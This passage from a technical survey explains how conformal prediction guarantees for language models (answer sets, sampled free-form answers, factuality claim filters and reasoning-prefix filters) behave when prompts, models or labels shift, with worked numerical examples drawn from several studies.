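The models' confidence when answering alone did not predict which would fail. Gemma and Qwen gave the correct answer almost the same average probability (0.75 and 0.77), yet Gemma kept its coverage while Qwen's fell by 29 points. A developer could have discovered this only by adding the speakers' answers and measuring the effect. Hu and Su acknowledge that four models are too few to establish a reliable ranking, but they found a similar order when they measured flips on one kind of task and coverage on another.

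Set size changed differently in Hu and Su's tests than in Wang and colleagues'. Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities into one combined predictor, and added a speaker with an official title to the prompts. When the speakers in the prompt unanimously gave a wrong answer, the combined predictor's coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%, and the share of sets with exactly one answer fell from 44.6% to 9.2%. No set could be empty, because the predictor's probability cut-off was about 0.10 and the likeliest of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25. The share of sets with two or more answers therefore rose from 55% to 91%.

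Here a developer who tracked set size would have had a correct warning. The sets grew under pressure to an average of 2.4 answers, but this was not enough to preserve coverage. When Hu and Su recalibrated on prompts that included the mistaken speakers, coverage returned to 90% and the average rose to 3.1 of the four options.

The cut-off helps explain why uncertainty emptied sets in one test and enlarged them in the other. If there are k options and the cut-off is at or below 1/k, the set always includes the most likely option, and spreading the probability more evenly tends to add others. If the cut-off is above one half, at most one option can pass, so spreading the probability more evenly can empty the set but not enlarge it. Between these limits, the set can either empty or grow.

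A 90% target leads to a low cut-off when the model is often wrong. This also happened in the study by Kumar and colleagues, where computer science sets averaged more than three of the four options. If the model knows a discipline well, a 72% target can lead to a high cut-off, which is probably why the psychology cut-off left so many sets empty elsewhere. A developer who wants to use set size as a warning therefore has to know the cut-off before deciding whether larger or smaller sets are worrying.

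Even with a low cut-off, the warning can fail on individual questions. Hu and Su looked at questions on which the wrong speakers changed the most likely answer from correct to incorrect. For the combined predictor, 12% of the sets for these questions contained only a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%, and the model's overall coverage was 63%.

A cumulative score appeared robust to the speakers' influence only because its sets no longer excluded any options, averaging 4.0 of the four. Such sets are almost certain to contain the correct answer, but they don't help the user choose it.

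### How closely exam subjects resemble deployments

These tests change the difficulty of the questions along with the subject. In Kumar and colleagues' test, the related medical subjects with small losses also had similar accuracy, so the results can't separate the effect of a shared topic from that of similar difficulty. Isolating the effect of the subject would require matching questions from two fields on how often the model answers them correctly, which none of these tests did.

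A complete switch of subject is also more extreme than many real changes. If coverage were 72% on psychology questions and 17% on mathematics questions, replacing a tenth of the questions in an all-psychology deployment with mathematics would lower overall coverage by only 5.5 points, to 66.5%.

The benchmarks are easier than a deployment in other respects. In each cross-subject test, the calibration and test questions come from the same collection and share its format. Kumar and colleagues point out that calibrating on one dataset and testing on another would be more realistic. Users' questions also differ in form from exam questions, and the tests with other agents' answers show that changing only the text around a question can reduce coverage.

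The size of the models limits the conclusions too. Qwen2.5-32B is the largest model for which Wang and colleagues or Hu and Su report losses, and current commercial systems are far more capable. A system that answers nearly every question correctly in every subject would leave little room for coverage to fall below these targets. But the wrong speakers reduced Qwen2.5-32B's coverage more than that of most of the smaller models, so a larger model can still be vulnerable to changes in form.

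The fixed list of options is the main limit on applying these results to ordinary use. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the correct answer is always on the list, so a system can reach full coverage by returning every option. People rarely give a language model a list of answers to choose from. When the model has to generate its own candidates, the correct answer may not be among them, and changing the threshold cannot then add it to the set.

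## Answer sets built by sampling free-form answers

A language model writing free-form answers could produce almost any text, so a system can't score every possible answer and keep those that pass. Instead, it samples answers from the model and decides which to keep and when to stop. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calibrate these decisions so that the final set is likely to contain an acceptable answer. The guarantee requires deployment prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. With sampling, a shift in prompts can also mean that the model no longer produces any acceptable answer within the number of attempts the system allows.

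### Sampling until the set looks good enough

For each prompt, the system starts with an empty set and repeats four steps until it stops or reaches its sampling limit, which was 20 in Quach and colleagues' experiments.

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. The similarity measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
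4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if a confidence function of the whole set reaches a third threshold.

One confidence function takes the highest quality score in the set, and another sums the scores. The simplest just counts the samples, so the system draws the same number for every prompt.

Suppose the quality threshold is 0.1 and the system stops once the best answer scores at least 0.6. Asked when a bridge opened, the model first writes 1932, which scores 0.3, so the system adds it to the set. The model then repeats 1932, which the system discards as a duplicate, and next writes 1923, which the system rejects because it scores 0.05. The fourth sample, 1937, scores 0.65, so the system adds it, stops, and returns 1932 and 1937.

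### A guarantee with two probabilities

Free-form questions can have many correct answers, so calibration needs a rule for recognising them. Quach and colleagues call this rule the admission function, which returns 1 if an answer to a given prompt is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The rule can be a person's judgement or an automatic comparison with a reference answer. Any acceptable answer counts as correct for coverage.

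The guarantee is

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1−ε ) ≥ 1−δ.

The inner probability is the coverage of one calibrated system on new prompts, and ε is its target miscoverage, written α elsewhere. The outer probability is over draws of the calibration data, and δ is the chance that calibration produces a system with too little coverage. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibrations give a system with coverage of 80% or more. This guarantee requires calibration and deployment prompts to be independent draws from the same source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

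The guarantee also depends on the admission function used in calibration. If that function is stricter than the user's own standard, the guarantee still holds for the user, but if it is more lenient, the system can meet its target with answers the user would reject.

### Learn-then-Test

Sorting one list of scores can't set three thresholds at once, so Quach and colleagues use Learn-then-Test, a framework that Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in 2021. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the null hypothesis that the true miscoverage is above ε. The developer may use the combination only if the test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis.

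The test counts the calibration prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer. If there are m such failures among n prompts, the p-value is

p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ m),

the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly ε. With 100 prompts and ε = 0.2, 13 failures give a p-value of 0.047 and 14 give 0.080. At δ = 0.05, a combination therefore passes with at most 13 failures, so the developer needs a measured miscoverage of 13% to certify 20%. With 1,000 prompts, just under 18% is enough.

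Testing many combinations also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. If 20 bad combinations each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Quach and colleagues avoid this by ranking the combinations on one part of the calibration data, then testing them in that order on the rest and stopping at the first failure. A bad combination can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

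Among the combinations that pass, the developer picks one that keeps the sets small and draws few samples after the first acceptable answer. If none passes, the method returns no combination.

### The results of 2023

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with models that are now several generations old.

| Task | Model | When an answer is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | A labelling program finds the same 14 labels as in the radiologist's report |
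| News summaries | T5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters | ROUGE-L similarity to a human summary is at least 0.35 |
| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | It matches a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation |

Over 100 random splits of each dataset, the average miscoverage never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on quality scores gave sets that were, averaged over the range of targets, less than half as large as those from drawing a fixed number of samples. For the longer texts, drawing a fixed number gave sets of comparable size, but stopping based on the best score wasted fewer samples. The hypothesis tests alone used nearly 3,000 labelled trivia questions in each trial, far more than split conformal prediction needs.

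In the worked examples for X-rays, ε was 0.7, so the sets had to contain an acceptable report for only 30% of the images. For one X-ray, the system stopped after three samples, and the third was acceptable by the labelling program's standard. Quach and colleagues point out that this report placed scarring in the wrong lung, an error the standard misses because the program's labels don't distinguish left from right.

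### When twenty samples are not enough

No threshold can recover an answer that the model never produced, as in Wang and colleagues' tests with sampled options. With a budget of 20 samples, miscoverage therefore cannot fall below the share of prompts on which all 20 sampled answers are wrong.

Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, illustrate this with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, on the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. The model produced a correct solution within 25 samples for about 85% of the problems, which rules out a target miscoverage below 15%. When they reran Conformal Language Modeling, about nine in ten calibrations produced no valid setting at a target of 20%, but almost all succeeded at 25%. They attribute the failures above the 15% limit to the filters, which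 sometimes discard correct solutions.

During calibration, the developer learns that the budget is too small because no setting passes. The system does not repeat this check after calibration, so it keeps returning sets no matter how often the model fails.

If each sample is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 samples is acceptable is 1 − (1−p)^20. For p = 0.2, this is 98.8%. If a shift to harder prompts lowers p to 0.02, the chance drops to 33.2%, and no stopping threshold can raise it, because a threshold can only make the system stop earlier. Restoring 98.8% would take 221 samples per prompt.

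A calibrated system may lose even more coverage, since it usually stops before using its full sampling budget. With p = 0.2, 11 samples are enough for coverage above 90%. If the system draws 11 samples for every prompt, the same shift reduces coverage from 91% to 20%. Recalibrating on the new prompts could raise coverage from 20% to 33%, but raising it further would require a larger budget or a better model.

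The average success rate alone can't predict these losses. If p is 0.4 on half the prompts and zero on the other half, the average is still 0.2, but coverage can't exceed 50% however many samples are drawn. More samples help only on prompts that the model sometimes gets right, so they can't recover the coverage lost when a shift adds prompts it never gets right, such as questions about events after its training.

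### Three counts that can move separately

On a multiple-choice question, a developer can track only the number of options in the answer set. With sampling, the developer can track the number of samples drawn, the number of distinct answers kept, and the share of prompts that exhaust the sampling budget. The examples below use the bridge question's thresholds and a budget of 20 samples.

| What the model writes | Samples drawn | Answers in the set | Budget exhausted |
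|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer with a score of 0.9 | 1 | 1 | No |
| A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 | 1 | 1 | No |
| One answer in many wordings, each scoring 0.4 | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| A different answer each time, each scoring 0.2 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| A different answer each time, each scoring 0.05 | 20 | 0 | Yes |

A developer who tracked only the answers in the set could not tell a confident model from one that rewords a doubtful answer 20 times. The developer could tell them apart by the number of samples and whether the sampling budget ran out, but neither measure would distinguish the last three rows, where the model's behaviour and the size of the set differ greatly.

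If a model used to repeat the right answer and now repeats a wrong one with the same scores, all three counts stay the same. Confident errors on multiple-choice questions likewise leave set size unchanged.

The stopping rule also affects what the counts mean. If the system draws a fixed number of samples, only the number of distinct answers can change. If it instead samples until the quality scores add up to a threshold, a confident model can reach the sample limit. In one of Quach and colleagues' examples, the scores for a news summary had to total at least 1.02, which took nine samples. No single answer can score more than 1 and the system discards duplicates, so a model that kept repeating one perfect summary would run out of samples before reaching the threshold.

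In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues add the label "everything else" to the answer set when the correct answer may not be among the samples. They estimate the probability of unseen answers by dividing the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. For example, if three answers appear exactly once among 20 samples, the estimate is 15%. At a 95% coverage target on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the label appeared in 16% of their sets, compared with 70% for a version of Conformal Language Modeling that they extended with the same label.

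This estimate works well when the model gives varied answers when it is uncertain. But if all 20 samples give the same answer, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero whether that answer is right or wrong.

The counts can also change without any change in reliability. Quach and colleagues' quality score adjusts only partly for length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.83 and a 20-token answer scores 0.41. With a stopping threshold of 0.6, a shift towards questions with longer answers could make the system sample more and reach its sampling limit more often, even if the answers were just as accurate.

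Lin and colleagues note that open-ended answers affect how set size should be measured, and results for GPT-4o-mini illustrate this. On the prompts that Shahrokhi and colleagues' own method answered at a 15% target, the model wrote about 25 samples per prompt for both GSM8K and DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks. The samples for each prompt contained 22.5 distinct texts on GSM8K but only 4.7 on DS-1000, although DS-1000 was much harder for the model. Solutions written in sentences rarely repeat word for word, even when they reach the same number, whereas short programs often do. Noorani and colleagues reduce this problem by using a language model to group answers with the same meaning before counting them.

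Sampling settings also affect the counts. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, which tends to produce more varied answers. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* recommends treating such settings as part of an experiment's design. A developer who compares counts before and after a prompt shift has to keep the settings fixed.

### Predicting the number of samples in advance

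Shahrokhi and colleagues' method, generative prediction sets, decides how many samples to draw before the model has written any. For each calibration prompt, it records the position of the first acceptable sample, or 26 if none of the first 25 is acceptable. A predictor, trained on separate prompts, estimates from the prompt alone the probability p that a sample will be acceptable. If the estimate were exact, the number of samples needed for a target miscoverage α would be

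⌈ln α / ln(1−p)⌉.

For α = 0.1, this gives 4 samples when p is 0.5, 11 when it is 0.2 and 45 when it is 0.05.

The estimates are not exact, so the method adds a safety margin. Each calibration prompt's nonconformity score is the number of samples by which the formula fell short, and the margin is the conformal threshold for these scores. With a margin of 3, the three prompts would need 7, 14 and 48 samples. The budget is 25, so the system abstains on the third prompt. Conformal Language Modeling, by contrast, either finds a setting that it applies to every prompt or finds none.

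The table compares the two methods for GPT-4o-mini on MATH. Conformal Language Modeling uses the stopping rule that adds up quality scores, and generative prediction sets use the stronger of two predictors. The appendix labels the larger count in each pair as the set size, but a set can't contain more answers than the system drew. The two column headings are evidently swapped, and are corrected here.

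| Target miscoverage | Conformal Language Modeling: abstention rate | Samples | Set size | Generative prediction sets: abstention rate | Samples | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | – | – | 29% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| 20% | 92% | 23.3 | 20.1 | 7% | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 30% | 0% | 12.0 | 10.0 | 1% | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 40% | 0% | 7.9 | 4.9 | 0% | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Generative prediction sets can reach strict targets because an abstention counts as a success. When the system abstains, it formally returns the set of all possible texts, which must include a correct one. On DS-1000 with a 40% target miscoverage, coverage was 69%, but the system abstained on 30% of the prompts. When it did not abstain, fewer than 60% of its sets contained a working program. If a shift in the prompts made the system abstain more often, coverage measured this way could stay high while the sets for the remaining prompts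 got worse.

Whether a shift has that effect depends on the predictor. Shahrokhi and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o-mini's internal states, so their stronger predictor used those of Phi-2, a much smaller model, as it processed the prompt. If an update made GPT-4o-mini worse at mathematics, the predicted sample counts and the abstention rate would not change. If the prompts moved to a new subject, the predicted counts would change only to the extent that Phi-2's internal states reflected GPT-4o-mini's difficulties there. Even on a familiar task, the predictor did poorly on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, which Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute to having only 150 training prompts.

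Their guarantee assumes exchangeable prompts, and in each experiment they calibrate and test on the same benchmark. They point out that existing methods for approximate conditional coverage could be added directly, since the problem is now ordinary conformal regression.

### Returning one answer instead of a set

A user given a set of ten solutions to a mathematical problem still has to find the correct one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns a single answer, sampled only from answers whose score is at least a calibrated threshold. To compute the score, another language model rates its confidence in each claim of an answer, assuming that the earlier claims are true, and the ratings are multiplied together. Three claims rated 0.95 give a score of 0.86, and ten give 0.60. The system keeps or rejects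 each answer as a whole, which avoids the gaps that deleting doubtful claims from a finished answer can leave in an argument.

For some prompts, the model may never write an answer that passes. The system therefore treats abstention as one more possible answer, with a small fixed probability β and a perfect score. If a share q of the model's answers pass the threshold, the probability of abstaining is

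β / (β + (1−β)q).

If β is 0.05, for example, the system abstains 5% of the time when every answer passes, 9.5% when half pass and 84% when one in a hundred passes.

To set the threshold, the developer draws several answers to each calibration prompt and estimates how often an answer that passes contains an error. The developer then chooses a threshold that keeps a cautious version of this estimate at or below α. This guarantees a limit on the average error rate over calibration draws and new prompts, counting abstentions as correct. In practice, the guarantee applies to a system that draws a finite batch of answers and selects from those that pass. In tests on biographies and mathematical problems, Emmenegger and colleagues met the target error rate with more useful answers than a method that deletes claims.

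This guarantee also assumes exchangeable prompts. If the ratings fall after a shift, fewer answers pass and the system abstains more often. If the rating model rates the new false claims as highly as it rated the old true ones, the system abstains no more often and returns more errors. A separate model produces the ratings, so it might catch an error that the answering model repeats with high confidence, but only if the two models don't share the misconception.

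### The missing test on another domain

A limited search found no study that calibrated any of these methods on prompts from one domain and measured its coverage or error rate on prompts from another. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude distribution shift and conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous ones from their guarantee. They suggest that weighted p-values could extend the method to some kinds of shift, but did not test this.

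*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) has the closest experiment, which combines trivia questions from TriviaQA with mathematics problems from GSM8K. The calibration data contain 819 prompts from each, while the proportions in the test data vary at random and often strongly favour one. This is a substantial change in subject and in the form of the answers. However, the model, LLaMA-3-8B, writes only one response per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, so there is no sampling budget to exhaust and there are no sampled answers to count.

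## Filtering claims for factuality

The methods described so far keep or reject an answer as a whole, so they may reject a biography with twenty true statements because of one wrong date. Most readers would rather have the biography with the date removed. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a filter that deletes doubtful claims from a response and guarantees that everything left is true at least a chosen fraction of the time. In later tests, the guarantee failed when a different model wrote the claims, when false claims became more common, and when researchers moved a related filter from arithmetic to word problems.

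### From scored claims to a threshold

To filter a response, the system splits it into small claims that make sense on their own and gives each claim a score. It then deletes the claims that score at or below the threshold and merges the rest into prose. Unlike a nonconformity score, a claim's score is high when the claim looks credible.

In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 wrote the responses, split them into claims, scored each claim and merged the claims left after filtering. One of their scores measures a claim's consistency with five more GPT-4 responses to the same prompt. The claim gains a point for each response that supports it and loses a point for each that contradicts it.

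For calibration, the developer needs responses whose claims someone has labelled as true or false. Each response gets a cut-off, the lowest score above which all its claims are true. If the response has any false claims, the cut-off is the score of the highest-scoring one. Suppose a response has five claims, with scores of 0.95 (true), 0.90 (true), 0.70 (false), 0.60 (true) and 0.30 (false). Its cut-off is 0.70, which keeps only the first two claims. The true claim at 0.60 is lost because it scores below a false one. A response without false claims gets the lowest possible cut-off, since nothing in it needs deleting.

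The developer then picks the threshold from these cut-offs by the same rank rule as for answer sets. With 50 calibration responses and α = 0.1, it is the 46th smallest. If a new response is exchangeable with the calibration responses, its own cut-off is no higher than the threshold at least 90% of the time, and then every remaining claim is true. (Mohri and Hashimoto keep a claim that scores exactly the threshold, while the version described here deletes it. The difference matters only for ties.)

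Mohri and Hashimoto derive the filter from answer sets. A vaguer statement is compatible with more possible facts. For example, "born in Kentucky" is true of a person born in any town in the state. Deleting details therefore has the same effect as enlarging an answer set, but the user gets one readable text instead of a list. The guarantee extends to that text only if the merging step neither adds nor drops claims.

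The evaluation used 50 hand-labelled responses for each of three datasets: biographies from FActScore, search queries from Natural Questions, and competition problems from MATH. Before filtering, 25% to 30% of the biographies were free of claims labelled false or unverifiable, compared with about 75% of the responses in the other two datasets. Filtering raised the share for biographies to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. It raised the share for the other two datasets by about 15 percentage points, deleting a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH.

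When they calibrated on a random half of a dataset and tested on the other half, average factuality was close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 points across splits. They warn that the guarantee may not hold if the inputs change drastically, but they didn't test this, since they calibrated and tested within one dataset.

### A false claim above the threshold

Let M be the score of the highest-scoring false claim in a deployment response, or the lowest possible score if there is none. With a threshold t,

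factuality = Q(M ≤ t).

This has the same form as the formula for coverage, so the total variation bound also applies, with M in place of the correct answer's score. The number of claims kept, however, depends on the scores of all claims, true or false.

The table shows three responses filtered with a threshold of 0.80.

| Response | Claim scores | Claims kept | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.95 true, 0.90 true, 0.70 false, 0.60 true, 0.30 false | 2 | True |
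| Confident error | 0.95 true, 0.92 false, 0.70 false, 0.60 true, 0.30 false | 2 | False |
| Doubted truths | 0.75 true, 0.70 true, 0.65 true, 0.60 true, 0.55 true | 0 | True |

In the second response, a false claim with a score of 0.92 has replaced a true one with a score of 0.90. The filter still keeps two claims and deletes three, but one of the kept claims is now false. A developer who recorded only the share of deleted claims would see 60% in both cases.

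A shift can also reduce factuality without making the scores worse. Suppose each false claim has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The filter then keeps at least one false claim in about 10% of responses that contain 5 false claims, and in about 26% of those that contain 15. If users start to ask for longer biographies, or about people the model is less accurate about, the filter can miss its target even though it scores each claim as well as before.

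### Empty responses count as true

Filtering removes every claim from the third response in the table. The empty response still counts as factual, because empirical factuality is the share of filtered responses that contain no false claims. When Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted every claim about a Colombian high jumper, the user got a message saying that the model was uncertain and suggesting a search engine.

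If r is the share of responses that are not empty, and v is the share of those in which every claim is true, then

empirical factuality = (1 − r) + r × v.

Suppose empirical factuality is 90%, with empty responses counted as factual. Then v, the share of non-empty responses with no false claims, is 90% if no response is empty, 80% if half are empty, and 50% if four in five are. If nine in ten are empty, v is zero, so every non-empty response contains a false claim even though the filter meets its target. After a shift, empirical factuality could stay at 90% while r, the share of responses that are non-empty, fell from 100% to 20%. The risk of error in a non-empty response would then rise from 10% to 50%.

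*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports r and v alongside empirical factuality. A developer can measure r in deployment by counting empty responses, but someone has to check the claims to measure v.

A filtered response can still be nearly useless even if it isn't empty. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered biographies contained little more than the fact that its subject was an athlete who had competed internationally for Venezuela. Chen and colleagues also asked a language model whether each filtered response still contained enough correct information to answer the question. To separate the filter's effect from weaknesses in the original answer, they recalculated the share of sufficient responses using only questions where the unfiltered response had been sufficient.

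### Thresholds for different prompts and filters for reasoning

A single threshold can be too strict for easy prompts and too lenient for hard ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the prompt that the developer chooses in advance. If the features are topic labels, the guarantee holds within each topic, as in Mondrian conformal prediction. The level of the guarantee can also vary by prompt, so when a 90% guarantee would require deleting almost everything, the system can offer a weaker one and keep more of the text.

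This kind of threshold protects against changes in the mix of prompts only as far as the chosen features describe those changes. It does not protect against topics that were missing from the calibration data or topics on which the model has become less reliable.

Filtering is also difficult for reasoning, because a true step in a proof can make no sense once the filter has deleted the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only together with the steps that support it. This makes the output easier to follow, but the calibration still assumes exchangeable problems, so the method adds no protection against a shift in the prompts.

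### Calibrating on another model's claims

Chen and colleagues tested factuality filtering with calibration claims from a different model. They gave small open models a reference text with each question: a Wikipedia page for the FActScore biographies, background knowledge for 1,050 MATH problems, and a long answer for 1,000 Natural Questions queries. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, split the responses into claims and labelled them.

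For each dataset, they compared two calibration sets. The matched set had 50 randomly chosen queries answered by the same open model that wrote the test responses. The mismatched set had 50 annotated items that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study. (Chen and colleagues call these items claims, but Mohri and Hashimoto annotated 50 whole responses per dataset.)

When Qwen3-4B wrote and scored the test responses, mismatched calibration could push empirical factuality below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on MATH. Chen and colleagues plot these results but give no figures for the size of the drop. Factuality often missed the target on all three datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, and mainly on MATH and Natural Questions with SmolLM2-360M, a very small model.

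Chen and colleagues tried several entailment scorers, small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. When Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, some scorers still met the factuality target after the change, but they kept few of the true claims. This is weak evidence of robustness, since a filter that deletes nearly everything can meet any target. The same scorers did worse when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the responses.

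GPT-4's accuracy may explain why the damage was greatest on MATH. About three quarters of its MATH responses contained no false claims, so only about a dozen of the 50 calibration responses had a cut-off above the minimum. If a smaller model makes false claims in more of its responses, or if its false claims get higher scores than GPT-4's did, the threshold will be too low. GPT-4's biographies were much less accurate, which would have made the threshold stricter and may have limited the damage there.

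Sampling noise also complicates the comparison. With 50 calibration responses, the factuality of a single threshold has a standard deviation of about 4 points at a 90% target and 5.5 points at an 80% target, even without a shift. A small shortfall for one model on one dataset is therefore weak evidence. The repeated failures are stronger evidence, but they are not independent because each dataset has only one set of GPT-4 responses.

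Both calibration sets drew their prompts from the same benchmarks, so the mismatch was not strictly a prompt shift. The claims came from different models, and they were also produced and labelled differently. GPT-4 had answered from memory, and Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled its claims by hand. The open models had a reference text, and GPT-5-nano labelled their claims.

Changing the labeller could matter by itself, because a single changed label can move the cut-off of a whole response. Two graduate students who labelled 200 biography claims for Chen and colleagues agreed on 73%. GPT-5-nano agreed with each student about as often, on about 77% of the claims, but the guarantee can only be as meaningful as the labels.

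Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should collect calibration data with the same generator and scorer they will deploy. The settings should match too, since in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, the configurations that made answer sets invalid differed in temperature and quantization (the precision at which a model stores its weights).

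### Adding plausible falsehoods

In another test, Chen and colleagues left the calibration data unchanged but replaced 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with false ones, which they call distractors. GPT-5-nano generated the distractors by turning claims into plausible falsehoods. A language model then judged whether it might have produced the false claim itself, and the procedure repeated until the answer was yes.

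Empirical factuality fell sharply for Qwen3-4B and two other small models as the share of distractors rose. On MATH, it dropped quickly even at 10% distractors. Changing one number can make a mathematical claim false without making it look less credible.

A simple calculation shows why a small share of distractors does so much damage. Suppose a filtered response has ten true claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being replaced by a distractor that gets the same score. The chance that all ten claims are still true is 0.9^10, or 35%. With a 25% chance of replacement, it is 6%. The filter still keeps all ten claims, so the shares of deleted claims and empty responses would not change.

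Real scorers can detect some distractors, so the counts would probably change somewhat, but Chen and colleagues' measurements don't show by how much. For the filter calibrated on clean data, they report empirical factuality and power (the share of true claims the filter keeps). A developer can't calculate power in deployment, because that requires knowing which claims are true. Power can also stay the same while the total number of claims kept rises or falls.

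Setting a very high target recovered some factuality, but the filter then deleted many more true claims. Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the filter by adding distractors to the calibration data. They kept the share of distractors in the test responses at 25% and tried shares of 10%, 25% and 50% in calibration. Factuality was still far below the target with 10% and rose to the target with 25%. With 50%, the filter was stricter than necessary.

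The repair left many more responses empty, most severely on MATH. A response's cut-off is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, so distractors that score as well as true claims raise the cut-offs, and with them the threshold, until both kinds of claim are deleted. The repair therefore restored the guarantee largely by returning less text. It also required knowing how common the distractors would be, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not.

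### From arithmetic to word problems

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, tested a change in the problems themselves. Their method, CROP, gives each written step of a model's reasoning a risk score and keeps only the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. If the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.03 and the threshold is 0.16, CROP keeps the first two steps. A claim filter would also keep the fourth, which may depend on the doubtful third.

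An error here means that the kept part contains at least one step labelled as wrong. For a target risk α and n calibration solutions, CROP takes the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of calibration solutions with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The transfer test used two datasets of solutions written by a language model, one with 1,500 solutions to nested arithmetic expressions and the other with 1,319 solutions to GSM8K word problems. With a 5% target, Cheung and colleagues fitted the risk score and set the threshold on one dataset, then applied both to the other. The table compares the results with the ranges for the three fitted scores they tested within each dataset. Cheung and colleagues don't specify which score they transferred.

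| Fitted and calibrated on | Used on | Kept parts with an error | Mean share of steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 4.1–4.7% | 78–97% |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 4.3–4.9% | 40–63% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 14.8% | 69.9% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 5.1% | 69.0% |

Moving from arithmetic to word problems raised the risk to nearly three times the target, while the reverse move left it close to the target. Much of this difference comes from how often the original solutions were wrong. Keeping every step of every arithmetic solution gives a risk of 8.3%, so about 8% of those solutions contain an error, and the risk in the reverse direction could not have exceeded that however badly the filter worked. The counts for the two datasets together imply that about 21% of the solutions to GSM8K word problems contain an error.

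The difference in error rates also affects the threshold. Calibration used a fifth of each dataset. For arithmetic, that was about 300 solutions, of which about 25 contained an error. With a 5% target, the rule allows up to 14 failures, so the filter may miss the error in more than half of the faulty solutions. On GSM8K, about 55 of the 264 calibration solutions contained an error, and the rule allows only 12 failures, or about one in five of the faulty solutions. The arithmetic miss rate would give a risk of about 12% on GSM8K, because errors are more common there.

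The rest of the increase came from worse detection. A risk of 14.8% means that the filter missed the error in about 70% of the faulty GSM8K solutions. In the reverse direction, it missed the error in about 61% of the faulty arithmetic solutions, roughly three times the rate that calibration had allowed. The risk was still close to 5% because faulty solutions are much rarer in arithmetic. The transferred filter kept 69.0% of the arithmetic steps, not much more than the 62% that random scores kept at a similar risk when Cheung and colleagues calibrated them on arithmetic.

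With the transferred scores, solutions that the filter kept whole were no more likely to be correct than the average solution. On GSM8K, the filter kept 62.5% of solutions whole, and solutions that were kept whole but faulty made up 13.3% of the total. About 21% of the solutions kept whole were therefore wrong, the same share as among all GSM8K solutions. On arithmetic, about 8% of the solutions kept whole were wrong, which was also no better than the average.

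The transfer changed the subject, format and difficulty of the problems at once. Cheung and colleagues compared difficulty more cleanly within the arithmetic data by applying one threshold to expressions at four complexity levels. Errors appeared in 2.3% and 2.2% of the kept parts at the two lower levels, and in 5.6% and 7.3% at the two higher levels. A developer who calibrated on the full mix and then received only the hardest expressions would miss the 5% target, even though the subject and format had not changed.

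Longer reasoning had a similar effect. When each dataset had its own calibrated threshold, the risk across both datasets was below 5% for solutions with two to nine steps but 9.7% for those with ten or more. A long solution has more steps at which an error can pass the threshold, and in these data the longest solutions were also more likely to contain an error.

### Whether the amount of deleted text revealed the loss

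A low share of kept text does not by itself indicate failure. When Cheung and colleagues calibrated CROP separately on each of six datasets, the risk stayed between 4.3% and 5.1%, while the average share of steps kept ranged from 22% to 97%. The share is informative only when a developer compares it with its usual level under the same threshold.

That comparison would have given a warning about the transfer from arithmetic to GSM8K. All three fitted scores had kept at least 78% of the steps on arithmetic, but the transferred filter kept 69.9% on GSM8K. The filter deleted more text, but not enough to control the risk. In the transfer from GSM8K to arithmetic, the share of steps kept rose from at most 63% to 69.0%, and the risk stayed near the target. However, this is only one pair of datasets, and the two transfers kept almost the same share of steps even though their risks differed by a factor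 of three.

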